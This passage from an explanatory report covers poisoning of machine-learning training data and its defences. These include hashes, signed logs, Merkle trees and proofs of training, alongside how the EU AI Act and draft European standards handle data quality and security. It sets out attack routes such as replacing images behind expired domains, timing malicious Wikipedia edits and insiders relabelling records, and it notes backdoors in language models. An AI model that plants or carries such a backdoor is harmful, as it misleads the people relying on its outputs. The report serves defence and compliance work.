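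Perceptual hashes are more tolerant because they give similar results for pictures that look alike, so a resized photo still matches. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match the perceptual hash of the original. In many clean-label attacks, the altered image already looks almost the same as the original, so it might match without any extra effort.

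As a compromise, a developer could keep a changed image if its domain has had the same owner since the maintainer listed the image. This would have stopped the attack that used expired domains and kept many resized photos. It would not stop an owner who turned malicious or an intruder who broke into the website. Ownership records can also be misleading. Carlini and colleagues, searching for real attacks, found two domains that seemed to have changed hands, but the owners had only let their registrations lapse for a while.

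The most reliable solution is to keep a copy of every image, which avoids both the attack and the losses. A company that can afford the storage can do this privately after its first download, but it can't recover images that changed before then.

### Files that were already false or harmful

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was accurate, legal or safe at that time.

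LAION (2024) says it calculated hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, to keep out replaced images. That December, a researcher at Stanford reported that the list contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. Comparing hashes on download would not have excluded these images, because they were already at those addresses when LAION calculated the hashes.

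LAION used the stored hashes to clean up the list. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images, and LAION searched for matches without having to open any picture. It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead. A hash can therefore identify a known bad file as well as a known good one, but only after somebody has recognised the file as bad. People still use the cleaned lists. One had 1,781 downloads in a month, according to LAION's page for it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

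A hash can only reveal changes made after it was calculated. LAION released LAION-5B in 2022 and calculated the hashes the following year. Unless it used copies saved during the original collection, the hashes would also match any image that someone had replaced in between. Maintainers should calculate each hash from the same copy that they filter and inspect. Inspection also has limits. Han and colleagues report that professional annotators miss most clean-label poisons.

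Wikipedia's snapshots are also vulnerable to tampering, even though a hash can show that a developer received the right file, because everyone gets the same one. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but if someone adds a false statement just before Wikipedia copies an article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article into a snapshot, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated from 18 months of past edits that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have ended up in a snapshot. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they note that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would make such large numbers unlikely. However, most attacks need far less than 6.5%.

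Researchers have suggested two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about nine in ten articles from a single malicious edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number left in the snapshot by about four-fifths. Both changes would help less with rarely visited articles and with false statements that no editor recognises.

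The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, changed its snapshots in January 2026, but for a different reason. The foundation began publishing files from a new, more stable system and stopped producing a second snapshot each month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on its project tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. Fewer snapshots give attackers fewer opportunities, but the plan doesn't include a waiting period for corrections.

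A quality check can sometimes catch an error that a hash misses. In September 2025, users reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that a file in the English Wikipedia snapshot was 74.9 gigabytes, about three times its usual size. A check on file size would have flagged the file, whereas a hash calculated from it would have matched every copy.

### Insiders who can change the hashes

The hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed assumes that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. Someone who can edit the list can replace a hash, change a caption or send different lists to different developers. Signing the list would stop an intruder who lacks the key. According to *Sentry* (2025), existing machine-learning systems have no check that a dataset is authentic, partly because hashing very large files slows them down. Its system does the hashing on graphics processors,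 which developers already use for training, and is many times faster than a version on ordinary processors.

Insiders are harder to stop because they may have permission to edit the data, the hashes or both. For instance, an employee of the lender in the earlier examples could use their authorized access to the database to relabel all 100 unrepaid loans in one region as repaid.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on models trained on sound recordings, proposes a design that would expose this change. Each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. A program hashes every record together with its label, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. Changing one label changes the root, so the training program compares the root with the signed one before loading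 any data and stops if they differ. For a batch of 10,000 loans, confirming that one record belongs to the batch requires about 14 other hashes instead of the whole dataset.

An insider who holds the signing key could relabel the loans, calculate a new root and sign it. *Poisoned Acoustics* therefore suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording dataset hashes in such a log before training begins, so that nobody can later change the recorded hashes to match altered data.

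| What an insider can change | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|
| The data | Comparing them with the stored hash |
| The data and the stored hash | Checking the signature |
| The data, the hash and the signature | Comparing the hash with an earlier one in a log the insider can't edit |
| The data before anyone has hashed them | Outside evidence, such as bank statements |

The log shows that two versions exist, but someone still has to compare them and ask why they differ. If the lender kept a hash of each record, the comparison would show exactly which records had changed. It would reveal that 100 records had changed, all from the same region, even if the batch had passed every drift check.

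An access log adds the name of the account that made each change. If the root has changed but the access log contains no edit, someone has bypassed the logging or deleted an entry. For this check to work, the lender should store both logs where the people who edit the data can't alter them, and give the signing key to someone else. An employee with a plausible excuse could still get a false correction approved.

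Signed delivery records help distinguish a dishonest insider from a dishonest supplier. In *Attestream* (2026), the supplier and the recipient both sign a record of each delivery, which includes the hash of the data, and store the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. For example, if a lender buys labelled data from a broker and the lender's copy no longer matches the signed hash, the data changed after delivery. If the copy still matches but the labels are false, they were false when the broker sent them, and the broker can't deny having sent them. Each record also links to the models trained on that delivery, so the lender could find every model that used the false data.

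### Showing which data a model was trained on

Signing a dataset doesn't prove that anyone used it for training. *Datasig* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, says that most organisations can't say which data they used to train a model. It proposes a way to fingerprint training data without keeping a copy of the whole dataset, since storing it all is often impractical.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a fuller record that lists the versions and hashes of the datasets, the sampling method, the code, the settings and a checksum of the training logs. The developer signs the record and ties it to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different model. This record contains much more than a list of past owners, which would be enough to meet ISO's definition of provenance.

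But the developer writes this record, and a signature doesn't make it true. An insider who runs the training could list the approved loans, sign the record and train the model on an altered copy. Cryptographers have tried to address this problem with proofs that a training run used particular data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs, which show which batches of data a run used, with provenance records of the datasets it was allowed to use. It warns that verifying the training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

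These proofs require a lot of computation, and some methods work only for very small models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reduces the computation by checking a random sample of the training process, with a known limit on the chance of missing a violation. Its method can also show that a run did not use certain data, which most earlier methods could not do. A lender could then confirm that a contractor had left out a dishonest broker's loans, provided someone had already identified those loans.

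## The EU AI Act and government guidance on data quality and data security

Signatures, logs and proofs of training are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require the companies behind some AI systems to protect their training data. Article 10 covers data quality, and Article 15 covers attacks on the data.

Both articles apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applications and most that assess people's creditworthiness. A model trained on the loan records in the earlier examples would probably count. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A lender that builds its own model is therefore a provider. If it buys a finished model, the provider is the software company that sells it.

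The duties do not apply yet. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers now have until December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

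### What the two articles require

Slides by Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quote the wording of Article 10. Davenport leads the working group that is drafting a European standard on datasets. Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, representative enough of the cases the system will handle, and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Providers must judge all of this against the system's purpose.

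Article 10 also lists the practices a provider must have in place. They cover the origin of the data, how people collect, label and clean them, what the data are supposed to measure, possible biases, and gaps that would prevent compliance. The list does not mention deliberate changes to the data. The original text of the article requires security measures only when a provider uses sensitive personal data, such as information about health, to look for bias. The provider must then restrict and document access to the data. This rule protects people from misuse of their data rather than from harm caused by a poisoned model.

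Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning.

The words "where appropriate" let the measures depend on the risk. A lender that trains a model only on loans it has checked against bank statements could justify fewer measures than one that relies on reports from 40 brokers.

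The same paragraph covers "model poisoning", in which someone tampers with a ready-made component that the provider uses in training. This matters to a company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, because it usually can't search the model's training text for a few hundred harmful documents. The company would have to test the model or get assurances from the firm that trained it.

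### Which article covers a false label

Article 10 is about the state of the data, so a false label is an error whoever caused it, while Article 15(5) depends on someone's intent. The table applies both articles to changes described in earlier sections.

| Change | Is it an error under Article 10? | Is it an attack under Article 15(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty import mislabels 100 loans | Yes | No |
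| An intruder relabels 100 loans | Yes | Yes |
| An employee with permission to edit the data relabels them | Yes | Unclear, because the employee is not a third party |
| An approved broker reports false repayments | Yes | Unclear, because the lender authorised the broker to send reports |
| Someone adds clean-label poison to a set of medical images | Possibly not, because every label is correct | Yes |

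The two unclear cases depend on whether the sentence on data poisoning covers only attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That phrase appears in the general duty to withstand attacks, but not in the sentence on data poisoning. A regulator could therefore apply that sentence to anyone who manipulates training data, including employees and suppliers. This seems the better reading, because a false label does the same harm whoever entered it. No regulator has had to decide, because the duties don't apply yet.

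Article 10 would still cover the employee and the broker, since their false labels are errors. It is unclear how hard a provider must look for such errors. "To the best extent possible" could mean running the usual quality checks, which would pass the relabelled loans. It could also mean comparing labels with outside evidence whenever a supplier could gain from false ones. A lender that had the bank statements but never looked at them would have trouble arguing that it had met this standard.

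The last row shows why Article 10 can't replace Article 15(5). A dataset can contain a backdoor even if it is relevant, representative, complete and correctly labelled.

### The draft European standards

The articles set goals but don't specify how to test whether a provider has met them. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to supply the details. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but some will create a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities will presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the parts of the law the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies once the Commission has checked that a published standard accurately reflects the Act and has had a reference to it printed in the EU's Official Journal.

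One draft deals with datasets and another with cybersecurity. (The letters "pr" mark a draft.)

| | prEN 18284 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quality and governance of datasets | Cybersecurity of AI systems |
| Article | 10 | 15(5) |
| Progress | Project began in September 2024 | Public comment began in May 2026 |
| Data poisoning | Outline refers readers to cybersecurity | Separate clauses on defences and testing |

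Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity yet. DIN, the German standards body, lists prEN 18284 as a project but shows no draft for public comment. The cybersecurity draft is further along, and DIN accepted comments on it until July 15, 2026. DIN's catalogue entry for the draft gives January 2027 as the planned publication date and "Not Harmonized" as the legal status. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a related standard on quality management systems, EN 18286, as published in 2026.

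To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that draft AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the public comment stage ended with a positive result. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weakness that reviewers found in its clauses on poisoning could remain in the first edition.

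StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* gives the scope of prEN 18284. The standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and will cover design choices, data collection and preparation. The scope doesn't mention attackers, but Davenport's outline of the draft from June 2025 had separate sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations (labels), both of which referred readers to cybersecurity.

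### What the cybersecurity draft covers

The draft standard prEN 18282 divides defences against data poisoning into the five tasks named in the Act. It defines detecting as identifying an attack or an attempted one, and controlling as limiting the consequences over time. In the case of the relabelled loans, the lender might detect the attack by noticing that a region has no unpaid loans left. It might then control the consequences by sending new applications from that region to a person until it has retrained the model.

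Quality checks count as a means of detection under the draft. Detection can rely on "data characteristics" or deviations from expected operation, and it can take place during training. A drift check or an outlier filter would fit this description, so a provider could present its existing quality checks as its defence against poisoning, although these checks miss many deliberate changes.

The draft has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning and a longer one on adversarial testing, but only the longer one has a subclause on what the attacker is assumed to know. Poisoning tests should also specify this, because the filters that Koh and colleagues tested failed against attackers who had planned around them. A provider that tests its filters only with random label flips could pass its own test and learn little about its security.

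The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and refers providers to existing standards for the security of ordinary computer systems. If an intruder steals an employee's password and relabels some loans in the training data, ordinary cybersecurity standards cover the stolen password, prEN 18282 covers the manipulation of the data, and prEN 18284 covers the false labels. If a different team follows each document, work on the incident could be split among three teams.

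prEN 18282 also does not replace rules on data governance. Providers are expected to use it with the other standards for the Act, but its annex on related standards is only informative. The draft has no normative references, which are documents that readers must also apply. So although the dataset outline refers readers to prEN 18282 for cybersecurity, prEN 18282 does not require them to apply the dataset standard.

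The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from ISO/IEC 27000. Article 10 uses almost the same terms for data quality, an overlap that may be unintended. A security team that took the definition literally would measure what the dataset standard already covers.

CEN and CENELEC could not easily leave the subject to the committee that already writes their general cybersecurity standards. One reason, according to Davenport, is that the committee's work supports the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not cover all the systems that the AI Act covers.

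### Whether ISO/IEC 5259 is enough

Following ISO/IEC 5259, or even holding a certificate for Part 3, does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted several parts as European standards, but the presumption also requires a reference in the Official Journal. The catalogue page for the European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-2 shows no connection with the Act, while the page for prEN 18282 lists both the Act and the Commission's request for standards.

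The CEN and CENELEC technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) links ISO/IEC 25012 and ISO/IEC 5259-2 to the Act's articles on data. A lender could use the ISO measures to document how complete and accurate its records are, but it would have to make its own case that the records meet Article 10 and would need separate evidence for Article 15(5).

### What practitioners mean by data quality

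Two studies from the University of Amsterdam looked at how people who build machine-learning systems in the EU deal with data quality and the law. Both used a list of nine aspects of data quality: accuracy, traceability, relevance, timeliness, completeness, documentation, accessibility, security and freedom from bias.

Security is on the list, but the studies define it as protecting personal data from unauthorised disclosure or misuse. Their tables match it to privacy provisions in the AI Act and to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but not to Article 15. Under this definition, reading a borrower's file without permission is a security problem, but it is less clear that sending in a false repayment, as a broker might, is one.

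The larger study, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries. Starting in November 2024, the researchers recruited respondents by sending the survey to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asking them to pass it on, and advertising it online. This method reached many kinds of practitioner, but the sample isn't random, and almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

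Respondents could choose several answers to most questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| What do you do to manage data quality? | Fill in missing values | 66% |
| | Match the data to the project's goals | 54% |
| | Verify accuracy, for example with range and format checks | 50% |
| Which problems do you face? | Missing values | 43% |
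| | Lack of documentation | 41% |
| | Incorrect values | 33% |
| Which features should tools have? | Automatic validation | 37% |
| | Security features | 24% |

Only half the respondents chose accuracy checks, so many teams may lack even the basic checks that stop crude tampering. TensorFlow Data Validation was among the most widely used tools, though 22% of respondents relied on their own scripts and in-house software. The main reason for dealing with quality problems, given by 68%, was their effect on the model's performance. Checks made for that reason offer little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoor can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged.

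The survey can't show how many practitioners think about poisoning, because its answer options came from the nine aspects, which don't include deliberate changes to training data. The 24% who wanted security features may have had encryption and access control in mind. The omission of tampering is still informative, because the researchers drew the nine aspects from the technical literature and EU law.

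For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), the same four researchers, Wang, Irion and colleagues, also interviewed 14 people between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, many of them in finance, and four worked in legal and compliance roles at audit firms. Most were at large organisations. They discussed their own work and three invented situations.

In one situation close to a poisoning risk, a team receives an outside dataset that could make its model more accurate, but nobody knows how the supplier collected the data, and management wants to use it quickly. Several participants would have blocked the dataset until they knew its origin and whether they could use it lawfully. An engineer called a dataset from an untrusted source "a time bomb". Others admitted that deadlines sometimes take priority, and one might have experimented with the dataset first.

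Their stated worries were mainly about the law, but the delay they wanted would also help against poisoning, because a team that finds out who collected the data and how can then ask who might have altered them. The experiment is risky because, if the poison is a backdoor, the results will probably show the better accuracy that management hoped for, giving the team a reason to keep the data.

Participants also described conditions that would help an insider. To work faster, some teams gave many people access to data, even when this broke internal rules. Participants often lost track of earlier changes once data had passed between teams. One said that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean questioning five teams and searching seven tools. Some reconstructed these histories only after something had gone wrong. Fourteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, but each habit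 would make it harder to find out who had relabelled a region's loans.

Participants described a similar problem in one organisation, where the data team believed the legal team was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal team believed the data team had them under control. Quality and security teams could easily make the same mistake, each assuming the other was checking for false labels from a supplier.

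### Guidance that starts from an attacker

Several public bodies have written security guidance that covers training data. None of it is binding in the way the AI Act is, but it is more specific about attackers than the quality standards are.

*AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partner agencies, covers how someone could gain access to the data at each stage. Besides provenance records and hashes, it recommends digital signatures on each trusted revision of a dataset, access controls, encryption and secure computing infrastructure. A quality standard might require a dataset to have a version number, and a signature also shows whether that version came from someone entitled to change the dataset.

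The guidance includes quality checks among its recommended defences. It recommends anomaly detection and data sanitization against poisoned records, and quality-assessment tools for choosing and filtering training data. It also treats drift as a separate risk and tells developers to distinguish it from poisoning. Natural drift usually starts with small changes, so a sudden large one is a reason to suspect tampering. This rule of thumb is useful, but it fails against an attacker who changes the data gradually, for example by shifting the rate of unpaid loans a little in each batch.

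Developers can use the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to build a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and controls, before they choose a defence. The data-quality standards don't describe this step. Poisoning aimed at particular cases or groups is especially hard to stop, and for this the taxonomy suggests combining data sanitization and validation with access control, provenance records and proof that the data are intact.

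*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It is based on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. It covers AI systems that people will use, and isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research. Slovenia published it as a national standard in January 2026.

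The British code requires developers to document where they got public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends recording the web address of each page and the time of collection. The record doesn't stop an attack, but if someone later reports that a website served false files during a certain week, the developer can look up whether it used them. The code also calls for checks and sanitisation that depend on where data come from, whereas quality checks usually apply the same rule to every supplier. A lender following the code could check a new broker's reports more strictly than its own records.

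ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, and prEN 18282 took its definition of data poisoning from that draft. The definition requires an attacker who manipulates training data to affect how the system behaves. It therefore excludes accidental errors, whereas a data-quality measure counts them together with deliberate changes. It is not yet clear how much weight the final text will give to ordinary quality checks.

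### One standard or two

The EU's separation of data quality from security has practical advantages. Judging whether a set of loans represents a lender's customers takes different skills from judging whether a filter would stop an informed attacker. The tests also differ, because a quality score can describe the average record but a security test has to cover the worst case. Attack methods change quickly, so CEN and CENELEC may want to update the security standard without revising the one on datasets.

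The legal duties also differ in scope. If a provider builds a high-risk system without training a model on data, Article 10 applies only to its testing data, but the provider must still protect the system from attack under Article 15. A single standard would have to explain repeatedly which parts applied to whom.

The case for a joint standard is strongest where one duty affects the other, as when a filter against poisoning makes a dataset less representative. Suppose 300 of a lender's 10,000 loans belong to self-employed borrowers with irregular incomes. An outlier filter removes the 500 most unusual records, including 100 from this group. The group's share of the data falls from 3% to 2.1%, even though all of its records may have been genuine. The filter reduces the risk of poisoning but creates a problem under Article 10, which requires training data to be sufficiently representative.

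Improving representativeness can also make it easier for an attacker to tamper with the data. If the lender buys 200 more records of self-employed borrowers from a single outside supplier, that supplier provides less than 2% of the whole dataset but 40% of the group's records. The supplier could change how the model treats these borrowers without altering anything else. A quality team would see a better representativeness score and would have no reason to tell the security team unless a rule required it.

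A third argument for a joint standard is that experts can write separate lists of checks for data governance and robustness and still leave poisoning out of both. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out, but neither its data governance list nor its robustness list has a check for poisoned training data. The data governance list includes access control, encryption and a log of changes to the data. The robustness list includes drift detection and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the red teaming is aimed at the finished product and the organisation's processes, not at the data.

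The researchers did not intend their lists to be exhaustive, and an assessor could add such a check. But they applied the lists to a system that the truck maker Scania could use to detect cyberattacks on vehicles, and attackers would have an obvious reason to corrupt what that system learns.

Merging the standards would not guarantee a better result. A single document could mention poisoning in one short clause, as ISO/IEC TR 24028 does, and leave it to people who mostly deal with missing values. Merging would probably also delay standards on both subjects, and prEN 18282 is close to publication.

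Two firmly linked standards therefore seem the better choice. The cross-references in Davenport's outline are a start, but they only direct readers to related text. The dataset standard should also require providers to measure representativeness again after a security filter removes records. The cybersecurity standard should require a new threat assessment when a quality team adds a supplier or changes a labelling method. Both standards could use a single provenance record.

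BSI, the British standards body, describes a planned overview of how the AI Act standards relate to one another. The overview won't give a presumption of conformity, but it could explain who should handle a false label from an approved supplier.

Providers can check for gaps between their quality and security teams before the standards are ready. A lender could have a tester copy the data, relabel the 100 unpaid loans in one region, and send the copy through the usual checks without telling either team. If the quality team passes the labels because they are valid and the security team passes the file because an authorised account changed it, the lender has found a gap to fix before December 2027.
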